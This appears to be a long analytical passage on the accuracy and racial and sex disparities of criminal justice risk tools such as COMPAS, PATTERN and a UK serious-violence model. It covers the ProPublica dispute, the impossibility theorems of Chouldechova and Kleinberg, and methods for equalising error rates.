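For serious violence as a whole, Setchi and colleagues report that roughly one in five of the men and one in 15 of the women the model flagged were flagged correctly. On data the model had not seen before, precision was 18% for men and 4.5% for women, or about one woman in 22. The figure for women is very uncertain because only about 70 women in the test data would have committed serious violence. For men, the likelihood ratio was a little under 5, about the same as for COMPAS. The published figures imply that the model flagged about 4% of men and found roughly a fifth of those who later committed serious violence. Its accuracy for men was 93.5%, while a model that flagged nobody would have scored about 95.5%.

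Three kinds of model, from a traditional weighted formula to machine learning, performed almost equally well, although equally accurate models can disagree about which individuals to flag. All three did better than the ministry's existing tool. The best single warning sign for men was violence in prison, but even among men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff, only about 17% later committed serious violence, four times the average for everyone in the study.

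The police data added nothing measurable. Strict rules on how long police can keep records left usable data on only about 23,000 people, or 8% of those studied. The ministry had expected information on mental health and addiction to be a strong predictor, but psychiatric problems were weak predictors in the study. The data on them were poor, however, and often self-reported. The study does not prove that such data are useless, but it gives the ministry little reason to collect them on hundreds of thousands of people.

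Setchi and colleagues also compared false positive rates across five ethnic groups and found no clear differences after adjusting for base rates and characteristics such as age. This suggests that the model treats people with similar characteristics alike. But people who will not be violent may still be more likely to be flagged in some ethnic groups than in others, because the adjustment removes differences that come from the records themselves.

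The Ministry of Justice does not use this model to make decisions about anyone, and in November 2023 it said it had no plans to give the predictions to police. But the study recommends that future probation tools take account of violence in prison and use the newer kind of model, so parts of the research may well end up in the tools probation officers use. The study also encourages police forces to develop their own predictors of serious violence, limited to people with convictions.

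### What counts as a false positive

Some people counted as false positives did offend but were never caught. Setchi and colleagues counted only convictions. If courts convicted only half of those who committed serious violence, the true precision for men would be about 36% instead of 18%. The adjustment would be smaller if police watched flagged people more closely, since they would then catch a larger share of flagged offenders than of other offenders.

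In other cases, the forecast was right but somebody prevented the crime. Probation officers supervise the riskiest people more closely, which Setchi and colleagues give as one reason precision can never be perfect. Suppose 18 out of 100 flagged men are convicted, and supervision stops another 7 who would otherwise have been violent. The records would show 82 false positives, although only 75 of the forecasts were wrong. An agency cannot tell which 7 men these were, but it can estimate how many by offering the extra supervision to a randomly chosen half of the flagged men and comparing the results. Without such a comparison, a police force could claim that any number of false positives were crimes it had prevented.

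Detention makes the same problem worse, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Pollanen considers this the most serious objection to the argument about pretrial tools. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the base rate must be higher among all defendants than among those released. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the necessary likelihood ratio only to about 16. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), whom Pollanen cites, found that releasing defendants judges disagreed about raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points.

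This reply is fairly good for borderline defendants, for whom a score is most likely to matter. But Pollanen also claims that the missing data make the analysis conservative, which seems backwards, because a higher base rate would make the flags right more often than the table shows. A tool may also look weaker than it is if researchers test it only on released defendants, since judges have already detained many of the people who were easiest to identify as dangerous.

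Errors in the records can also make a wrong flag look correct. John Pegram, the Bristol campaigner who asked what information the police held on him, was convicted of assault after he struck an officer in the face at a protest in 2017. The officer conceded that it appeared to be an accident. If a tool had flagged Pegram before the protest as likely to commit violence, the flag would have counted as a success in the force's statistics.

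In a sense, an 18% forecast can also be right even if the person stays out of trouble, because about four out of five people with that forecast are expected to. The mistake happens when an official labels 100 such people "high risk" and treats them all as if they were among the 18 expected to get into trouble.

### When the response is help

Low precision matters less when the agency offers help instead of punishment. If a court jails 100 people with a 12% risk of violence, it prevents at most about 12 offences, and the other 88 people spend months in jail though they would not have been violent. If a probation service instead gives the same 100 people an afternoon course that prevents a quarter of the violence, it prevents about 3 offences, and the other 97 people lose only an afternoon. The course could easily be worthwhile even if only 2% of the people flagged would have been violent.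 Doctors accept similar odds, and Pollanen notes that they may have to treat 3 to 100 patients for one to benefit from an effective treatment. Pollanen limits the argument about precision to decisions such as detention and does not rule out using forecasts for other purposes.

This is a good defence if the help works and the flag does no other harm, but neither is guaranteed. False positives also take up the time of the people who are supposed to help. One council worker in Bristol used to check all 30 names on a list of children that the exploitation models had flagged, but gradually stopped because it took so long. Rob Procter, a professor at the University of Warwick who advised the review of those models, pointed out that even one false positive can affect a whole family if officials believe that a child is being exploited.

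A flag meant for help can also be used for enforcement. Gary Davies, who led the Bristol team, recalled that the residents who gave their views accepted the use of their data to support them, but not "against us". It is hard to promise this when, as in Bristol, police and social workers share a database and the police build the models. A force that defends its low precision by saying it only offers help should therefore be able to show that officers cannot see the scores when they decide whom to stop, search or arrest.

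## Error rates by race and sex: the COMPAS dispute and other tools

Risk tools wrongly flag people in some groups more often than in others. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* is the best-known evidence of this. The American non-profit newsroom published it in 2016 alongside an article calling COMPAS biased against Black people. Most critics of the analysis accept the error rates it reported but dispute what they mean.

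### The Broward County figures

The reporters obtained COMPAS scores for all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They searched public records for new arrests up to April 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in just under 4%. After dropping people with less than two years of records, they had 7,214 defendants.

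COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The company calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted any score of 5 or more as a flag, because the company wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in people with medium and high scores. They defined the outcome as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
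|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, flagged (false positive rate) | 805 (44.9%) | 349 (23.5%) |
| Rearrested | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, not flagged (false negative rate) | 532 (28.0%) | 461 (47.7%) |
| All flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, rearrested (precision) | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. It more often gave lower-risk labels to white defendants who were later rearrested, mislabeling nearly half of them.

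The gap remained when the reporters excluded medium scores and flagged only scores of 8 or more. The false positive rate was then three times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The separate score for violence shows a similar gap, which Pollanen's paper on likelihood ratios also found.

ProPublica also compared defendants of the same sex and age band who had the same number of past offences, type of charge and later record of rearrest. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. This is a much stronger claim than a gap in error rates, because it suggests that the score treats similar people differently, but it has held up less well.

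### The vendor's reply: equal precision

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trades as equivant. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that its scales are racially biased. It relies on two measures it calls predictive parity and accuracy equity. Predictive parity means that a flag is right equally often for each group. About 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested, so a flag was slightly stronger evidence of rearrest for Black defendants.

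Accuracy equity means that the score ranks people equally well in each group. The reporters' own results support the claim that COMPAS does this. It correctly ordered pairs of white defendants 62.5% of the time and pairs of Black defendants 62.3% of the time. In an earlier study, the company had found 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculate correctly from the same defendants, but they divide the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by different totals. ProPublica divides by all Black defendants who were not rearrested, while Northpointe divides by all Black defendants who were flagged.

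### Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp: equal calibration

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data later in 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They worried that a poor study would discourage policymakers from using risk assessment and send courts back to unaided judgement, which decades of research had found less accurate. They did not defend COMPAS as a product or its use in sentencing.

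They kept 5,278 Black and white defendants and asked whether people with the same score were rearrested equally often, whatever their race. This test for calibration comes from professional standards for educational and psychological testing. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black people were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% at medium risk and 73% and 75% at high risk. The score was close to calibrated. Its errors were mostly in the low-risk group, where it understated the rate at which police rearrested Black defendants. Han and colleagues later confirmed this gap over time.

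Flores and colleagues also criticized the reporters' methods. They objected that the general and violent scales were built for people on probation or parole, while the reporters studied people awaiting trial. But Broward County did use the scales before trial, so this criticism applies as much to the county. They also objected to combining three risk levels into two, though the reporters had tried the other possible cut and found a wider gap. Their objection to the claim that COMPAS performs differently by race was stronger. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to be rearrested as low-risk ones, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants, but the difference fell just short of ordinary statistical significance. Even trivial differences can be significant in a sample of more than 10,000 people, so this is weak evidence that COMPAS performs differently by race.

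The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones, and when rearrest rates differ between groups, a calibrated score will normally produce unequal error rates. To equalise them, a court would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long also considers a hypothetical in which a flag brings a cash payment instead of jail, where equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for Black defendants to get the money.

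This does not show that COMPAS is fair, and Long does not claim it does. The 805 Black defendants in the table were still wrongly flagged. The findings of equal precision and calibration also depend on arrest records, which cannot reveal bias in the arrests themselves.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that models such as COMPAS make the racial bias in the data worse. This is harder to accept for COMPAS itself. They treat the Broward file as the company's training data, but the file records people whom the finished tool scored in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS also has no input for race, so race can affect the score only through other indicators, such as past arrests.

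### Errors in the data, and the problem of age

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year file. They meant to keep only people with two full years of records, but they also kept people scored too late to have two years of records if those people had been rearrested. Someone scored in June 2014 stayed in the file if arrested that August but was dropped if never arrested again.

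This error inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But with those error rates unchanged and a base rate of 36.2%, the precision of a COMPAS flag for all defendants drops from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore leaves the newsroom's main finding intact and lowers the vendor's preferred figure, though it does not by itself show that precision was unequal. Flores and colleagues used the same files, so their rearrest rates are probably too high as well.

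How the reporters handled age matters more for their claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than similar white defendants. They grouped people as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45, so a man of 26 and a man of 44 counted as the same age, even though age was the strongest predictor of a high score in their own analysis. If the Black defendants in the middle group were younger on average than the white defendants, the analysis would have attributed an effect of age to race.

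In 2020, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker found that COMPAS scores fall with age along a curve, not in steps. They concluded that the scores need not depend on race once age and criminal history are properly accounted for, though they also criticised the tool's secrecy. Their argument undermines ProPublica's estimate that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score after adjusting for factors such as age and criminal history. It does not affect the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated from simple counts of defendants.

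Most of the debate has been about Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, because a tool developed mainly on white people may work less well for other groups. It reported evidence of a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. ProPublica's own analysis had found that Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, so the conclusion depends heavily on the measure used.

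### Lay people and a formula with two indicators

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the Broward data to test whether COMPAS predicted rearrest better than ordinary people could. They took 1,000 defendants and recruited 400 people online, each of whom read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted who would be rearrested within two years. The descriptions gave each defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

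A typical participant did slightly worse than COMPAS. But when Dressel and Farid took the majority view on each defendant, the crowd was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula with only two indicators, age and number of past convictions, was also right about 67% of the time.

The crowd's mistakes also differed by race. It wrongly flagged 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS on the same people. The participants did not know anyone's race, so the gap must have come through age, criminal record and charge, and replacing the software with people would not have removed it.

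Dressel and Farid wrote in *Science Advances* that COMPAS used 137 inputs. The vendor, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items identify a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. It also pointed out that there was no independent sample to test the results on. According to Long, equivant says its pretrial prediction uses only six features.

The correction is fair, and it means that contrasting 137 indicators with two is misleading. But it doesn't show that the extra indicators help. The complaint about the sample is more serious, because a formula that fits Broward County may do worse elsewhere.

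In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and again found that people could match the algorithm when they were told after each prediction whether it was right, as the original participants had been. Judges rarely get this feedback. Without it, or when the outcome was rare, as violent rearrest is, people did worse than the algorithm.

Neither experiment tested judges, who see more information than a short summary and have other things to decide. The finding that accuracy on this data levels off early has lasted. In 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai still put the maximum accuracy of COMPAS at about 65%.

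### PATTERN, where equal precision fails

The COMPAS dispute is about which of two measures to prefer. PATTERN, the US federal prison service's tool, does worse for Black people on both.

Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible federal prisoners earn time credits towards early release or a move to home confinement or a halfway house. The risk assessment tool PATTERN adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. People in the two lower levels can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days, and everyone else earns 10. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the congressional watchdog GAO, a prisoner at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the credits count. Someone wrongly rated medium or high risk can therefore spend longer in prison.

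The latest validation is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Its consultants calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, and followed them for three years. They counted any return to federal custody and any rearrest except for minor traffic offences. Nobody had used the scores at the time, so they could not have influenced the results.

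Among men whom nobody rearrested or returned to custody, PATTERN would have rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. That gap is about as wide as the one in Broward County. But precision was also lower for Black men, at 66% against 72%, whereas with COMPAS it was slightly higher. The distribution tables in the validation allow a check at each risk level:

| Men with a new arrest or return to custody within three years | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
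|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low risk | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium risk | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High risk | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Black men reoffended less often than white men at every risk level. Among men with the same score, the reoffending rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for Black men than for white men, and 4.3 points lower for Hispanic men. This tool therefore lacks the defence that worked for COMPAS, that the same score means the same thing for everyone.

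PATTERN erred in the opposite direction for Native American men, understating their risk by 12.5 points compared with white men. More than half of those rated low risk were rearrested or returned to custody. Yet their false positive rate was 41%, the same as for Black men. Both can happen because 72% of Native American men had one of these outcomes, so most scored high, and only the other 28% could count as false positives.

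PATTERN has a second score, for violent rearrest, and there the direction of the difference changes again. Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be rearrested for violence, and 36% of the Black men it flagged were rearrested for violence, against 27% of the white men. Yet the false positive rate, the share flagged among those not rearrested for violence, was still higher for Black men, at 47% against 29% for white men. For Native American men it was 67%. A person needs a low rating on both scores to earn the extra credits, so these errors matter even for someone whom the general score rates correctly.

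The tool's overstatement of Black men's general risk has grown over successive validations. In 2022, the Attorney General changed the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the racial gap in ratings but could not change what a given score meant for each group. The National Institute of Justice calls the disparity its leading concern about the tool. Researchers are looking into replacing rearrest with reconviction as the outcome label, but GAO reported in 2026 that it was too soon to know whether they could get the data. The 2022 version was still in use.

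In a 2016 study of about 34,000 people under federal supervision, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found that Black people had higher average scores on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, but concluded that bias in the tool did not explain the difference. Lowenkamp was not a neutral party, since he was one of the critics of the COMPAS analysis and worked for the office that administers the federal courts. However, the study used the same kind of test that PATTERN fails.

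### Women

In Broward County, police rearrested 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS had rated high risk within two years of their scoring. Women were also 19% more likely than men with a similar age, record and charge to get a medium or high score. COMPAS's developer sold a version of the test for women, but the county did not use it.

PATTERN has separate formulas and cut-offs for men and women, and its labels are much closer in meaning for the two sexes. Among people rated medium risk, 56% of women and 59% of men had a new arrest or a return to custody. Among those rated high risk, 70% of women and 78% of men did. However, the separate cut-offs produce different error rates. PATTERN wrongly flagged only 11% of women who were not rearrested or returned to custody, against 29% of such men, but it missed 64% of women who were, against 30% of men. The people who set the cut-offs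 made a choice that favours women.

Racial disparities also remain among people of the same sex. White women were more likely than Black women to have a new arrest or a return to custody (34% against 27%). Yet PATTERN flagged 21% of Black women and 20% of white women, and its false positive rate was slightly higher for Black women (13% against 11%). A higher base rate often explains a higher false positive rate, but Black women had the lower base rate. At the same score, they were 7.9 percentage points less likely than white women to reoffend. This was already true in the data used to develop the tool, so changing arrest patterns alone do not explain it.

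In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, in a case that arose from a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued, among other things, that the use of the tool violated his right to due process because it took his sex into account.

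The court rejected this. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both, and that a more accurate score served defendants as well as courts. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required any report that includes the scores to carry warnings, including one that some studies have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority defendants.

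The Broward figures support the court's point about accuracy, but the same reasoning would justify using race as an input. Adding race to PATTERN would lower the scores of Black men and raise those of Native American men, and both changes would make the forecasts of rearrest more accurate. American law restricts official decisions based on race far more than those based on sex, so the case for using sex has to rest on something besides accuracy.

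### Tools whose error rates are harder to find

The Public Safety Assessment leaves out sex, so it may well overstate women's risk too. Its false positive rate is hard to state, though, because each court decides what to do at each of the six score levels, and validations more often report AUCs or the arrest rate at each score.

OASys, used in England and Wales, does include sex. A 2015 Ministry of Justice research compendium found that its scores ranked women more accurately than men, and white people more accurately than Black and Asian people and those of mixed ethnicity. Some of the ethnic difference remained after adjusting for differences in risk profile. A score that ranks a group less accurately will make more mistakes in that group at any given threshold, but ranking accuracy alone doesn't show whether the extra mistakes are false positives or false negatives. Setchi and colleagues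 found no clear ethnic differences, but in a research model, not in OASys.

The table below gives error rates for COMPAS and PATTERN. Readers can compare races within one tool and outcome, but they cannot compare the two tools, because COMPAS scored people awaiting trial in one county, while PATTERN covered people leaving federal prison, whom the researchers followed for a year longer. PATTERN uses different formulas and cut-offs for men and women. The precision figures for COMPAS come from the uncorrected data and are probably too high.

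| Tool and threshold | Outcome | Group | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, score of 5 or more | Rearrest within 2 years | Black | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| | | White | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| PATTERN general, medium or high | Rearrest or return to federal custody within 3 years | Black men | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| | | White men | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| | | Hispanic men | 23% | 39% | 66% |
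| | | Native American men | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| | | Black women | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| | | White women | 11% | 64% | 63% |
| PATTERN violent, medium or high | Violent rearrest within 3 years | Black men | 47% | 19% | 36% |
| | | White men | 29% | 28% | 27% |

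## Why error rates differ between groups, and what can be done

COMPAS had nearly equal precision for Black and white defendants but very unequal false positive rates. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because when two groups have different base rates, no tool can have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both unless it never flags anyone wrongly. A court that uses such a tool therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

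### The formula that links the errors

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a formula that relates these three measures to the base rate. The formula follows from the measures' definitions for a group of N people with a base rate of p.

1. In this group, p × N people will offend. The tool flags all of them except the share it misses, so it makes p × N × (1 − false negative rate) correct flags.
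2. For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who will not offend gives the false positive rate.

N cancels out, which leaves:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

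| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not offend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more future offenders, so it gets more correct flags. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so group A also gets more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer people who will not offend. Those people are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B.

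Closing this gap means changing the tool's miss rate or its precision in group A. If group A's false positive rate falls to 17% and precision stays at 60%, the tool has to miss 74% of the group's future offenders instead of 40%. If it still misses only 40%, its precision in group A has to rise to 78%, which requires a tool that ranks the group's members by risk much more accurately.

In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, and the false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. The formula splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates alone would make the rate 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested, which multiplies the ratio by 1.4. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces the ratio by about 15%.

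The formula is true by definition, so it can't explain why base rates differ or establish whether the result is fair. But it can show when base rates don't account for a gap in error rates. Given the base rates of women leaving federal prison, Black women's false positive rate would have been more than a quarter lower than white women's if precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups. With PATTERN, it was slightly higher.

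### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's result is about flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 40%, 40% have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
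- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will offend. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 500 future offenders in group A and 300 in group B, and future offenders have an average score of 60% in both. In group A, the future offenders' scores add up to 300 of the total of 500, which leaves 200 for the 500 non-offenders, an average of 40%. In group B, the future offenders' scores add up to 180 of the total of 300, which leaves 120 for the 700 non-offenders, an average of about 17%. The non-offenders' averages can match only if the groups have equal base rates, or if future offenders average 100%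 and non-offenders average 0%.

Neither exception helps much in practice, since nobody can predict offending perfectly and equal base rates don't guarantee a useful score. When base rates are equal, a developer could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless. More informative scores may also meet them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any exist.

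Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are. If the base rates are 40% and 38%, and calibrated scores average 60% for future offenders in both groups, non-offenders would average 27% and 25%, a gap of about two percentage points. The theorem also covers judges who work without software, because it applies however the scores are produced.

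*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists later proofs that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and that when base rates differ, any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal shares flagged conflict with each other.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) seems to contradict all this. It shows that a calibrated score can produce flags with equal error rates, even when base rates differ and the court uses one threshold for everyone. This is possible because the paper requires calibration of the score and equal error rates only of the flag.

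Groups A and B can illustrate this. Suppose the tool has only two scores for each group, and the court flags anyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 75% (400 people, 300 offend) | 56% (320 people, 180 offend) |
| Lower score | 33% (600 people, 200 offend) | 18% (680 people, 120 offend) |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

Every score is calibrated, and the error rates are equal. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem because the average score of non-offenders differs between the groups (42% in group A and 25% in group B). It is also consistent with Chouldechova's formula because precision differs (75% in group A and 56% in group B).

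The solution works only at some thresholds. A judge who used the same scores to detain people with a risk above 70% would detain 400 people in group A and nobody in group B. If the agency set the threshold at 60%, the developer would need new scores and might not find any that worked. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar give an exact test for whether a solution exists. Better data make a solution more likely.

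On COMPAS scores from Broward County, the method removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. But it starts with the most accurate scores available and then changes some of them, partly at random and separately for each group. Two defendants with the same record could get different scores because of a random draw, which would be hard for a judge to explain to either of them.

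*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how Hsu and colleagues (2022) adjust a model's output to meet several fairness criteria approximately, which leaves a choice of how much of each to give up. The 2026 paper itself lets people's behaviour respond to the rule, so base rates are no longer fixed, and proves that a designer can then achieve equal precision and equal error rates across groups. The result is theoretical, and using it would require knowing how defendants respond to a score that most of them never see.

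### Whether false positive rates should be equal

The case for equal false positive rates is based on the harm to people the tool wrongly flags. Chouldechova calculated that if every flagged person gets the same extra penalty, people who would not have reoffended receive, on average, that penalty times the false positive rate. If a flag meant 30 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who were not going to be rearrested would have spent an average of 13.5 days there, and white defendants 7. The flags were equally precise for both groups, but that does not reduce the extra time these Black defendants would have spent in jail. Chouldechova limits this argument to flags that bring penalties, since a flag can also bring help.

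Long opposes requiring equal error rates, arguing that a fair procedure uses its threshold to weigh the interests of the people it might get wrong. A court that detains everyone above the same level of risk gives a mistake about one person the same weight as a mistake about another. Long notes that Hunter and Schmidt wrote as early as 1976 that the two definitions of fairness almost always clash.

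False positive rates also depend on the mix of risk in each group. Suppose a calibrated tool gives everyone a score of either 70% or 30%, and a court flags everyone who scores 70%. Half of the 1,000 people in group C score 70%, compared with a quarter of the 1,000 people in group D.

- In group C, 500 people will not offend, and the court flags 150 of them, a false positive rate of 30%.
- In group D, 600 people will not offend, and the court flags 75 of them, a rate of 12.5%.

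The court has treated everyone with the same score alike. Now suppose police in group C's neighbourhood arrest another 500 people who pose no risk, and the tool correctly gives them very low scores. Group C's false positive rate falls to 15%, so the tool looks much fairer, though nobody in group C is better off and 500 people have been arrested needlessly. The false positive rate is therefore a poor target, because needless arrests can lower it.

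Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason to keep risk scores calibrated across races. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their race.

### When enforcement produces the base rates

These arguments against equal false positive rates take the base rates as given, but as described earlier, police catch different shares of offenders in different groups. Suppose that half the people in each group offend, and that police catch every offender in group A but only three in five in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the first table, and the 200 offenders police missed in group B count as innocent.

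If the tool flags those 200 people as often as it flags the offenders police caught, it flags 120 of them, which accounts for all 120 "wrong" flags in group B. The actual false positive rates would then be 40% in group A and zero in group B, a larger gap than the recorded one. Flags would be correct 60% of the time in group A and always in group B, although the records would show equal precision.

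This example is extreme, but it is also extreme to assume that the records capture both groups' offending equally well. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai strongly favour the view that enforcement explains the gap. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis that found police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They also estimate that Black people in the Broward data had risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. That estimate is weaker than it sounds, because the variables they list don't include the number of past arrests or convictions, which are among the main reasons for a high score.

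Policing probably explains part of the racial gap in arrests, and more of it for drug possession than for violence. Calibration is therefore a better guide when the outcome label is serious violence than when it is any new arrest. Equalizing false positive rates does not correct precisely for biased arrests, because it closes the whole gap in those rates whether or not policing caused it. Removing drug possession from the label deals with the bias more directly.

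Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that policy documents on AI offer little guidance on how to choose between competing versions of fairness. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that punishing people on the basis of a prediction violates their right to be treated as individuals, however evenly the errors are spread across groups. On that view, no adjustment to the model would make it acceptable for sentencing.

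### Separate thresholds

An agency that wants equal error rates can set a different threshold for each group, as PATTERN already does for men and women. This is cheap and needs no new model, but it leaves identifiable people worse off.

In the example of groups C and D, the court could reduce group C's false positive rate to 12.5% by flagging only 208 of its 500 high scorers. Since they all have the same score, it would have to choose them by lottery. It would release the other 292, about 204 of whom would offend. Or it could raise group D's false positive rate to 30% by flagging another 150 people whose risk is only 30%, about 105 of whom would not offend. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting the common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety, which is true when scores are calibrated and labels are reliable.

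The size of the loss depends on the data. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar tested a related adjustment on survey data about whether Americans could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Approving the same share of creditworthy applicants with more and less education raised the lender's expected loss by about 3%. Leaving sensitive information out of the model raised it by about 14%, and fewer creditworthy people in both groups got loans. Courts differ from lenders, but this result supports the earlier point that removing an indicator can be a worse remedy than using it carefully.

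### Training with a fairness penalty

Developers can also reduce the gap while fitting the model. Normally, the program looks for the weights that produce the fewest errors. A fairness penalty also counts differences in error rates between groups against each set of weights, and the developer decides how heavily. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, prefer allowing a small difference, such as up to five percentage points, to requiring exact equality, which makes solutions easier to find. They also want developers to state how much worse one type of error is than the other, which agencies seldom do.

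Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested this kind of method in an article that first appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2025. They used a search program that trains many versions of a model on reweighted data. The results below are for a version designed to equalise error rates, tested on 1,244 people from Broward County. (Their article treats "low risk" as the positive result, so its "false negatives" are false positives here.)

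| Model | Group | Flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Black | 296 of 621 | 27% | 24% |
| | Others | 135 of 623 | 10% | 50% |
| Adjusted | Black | 156 of 621 | 8% | 51% |
| | Others | 63 of 623 | 3% | 72% |

The adjusted model was almost as accurate as the standard one (75.9% versus 76.5%), but it flagged only about half as many people. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who reoffended. An agency could get a similar trade-off by raising the standard model's threshold, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fairness adjustment from the effect of flagging fewer people. Among people who did not reoffend, Black people were still nearly three times as likely to be flagged as others.

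The problem is clearer in a second version, which was designed to flag an equal share of each group. It flagged 14 of the 621 Black people and 9 of the 623 others, so the shares were nearly equal, but it flagged very few people in either group.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the loss from making a model fairer is overstated, because accuracy here means predicting rearrest, and rearrest is a biased measure of crime. If a model becomes worse at predicting biased arrests, society may lose nothing. This argument is good but incomplete. Of the 110 extra people whom the adjusted model missed, 71 were Black, and some of them may have been arrested only because police watched them closely. But nobody knows how many, because the data's only information about offending is arrests. The argument also doesn't cover the other 39 people, who were not Black. The loss may well be smaller than the accuracy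 figures suggest, but the experiment doesn't show that it is zero.

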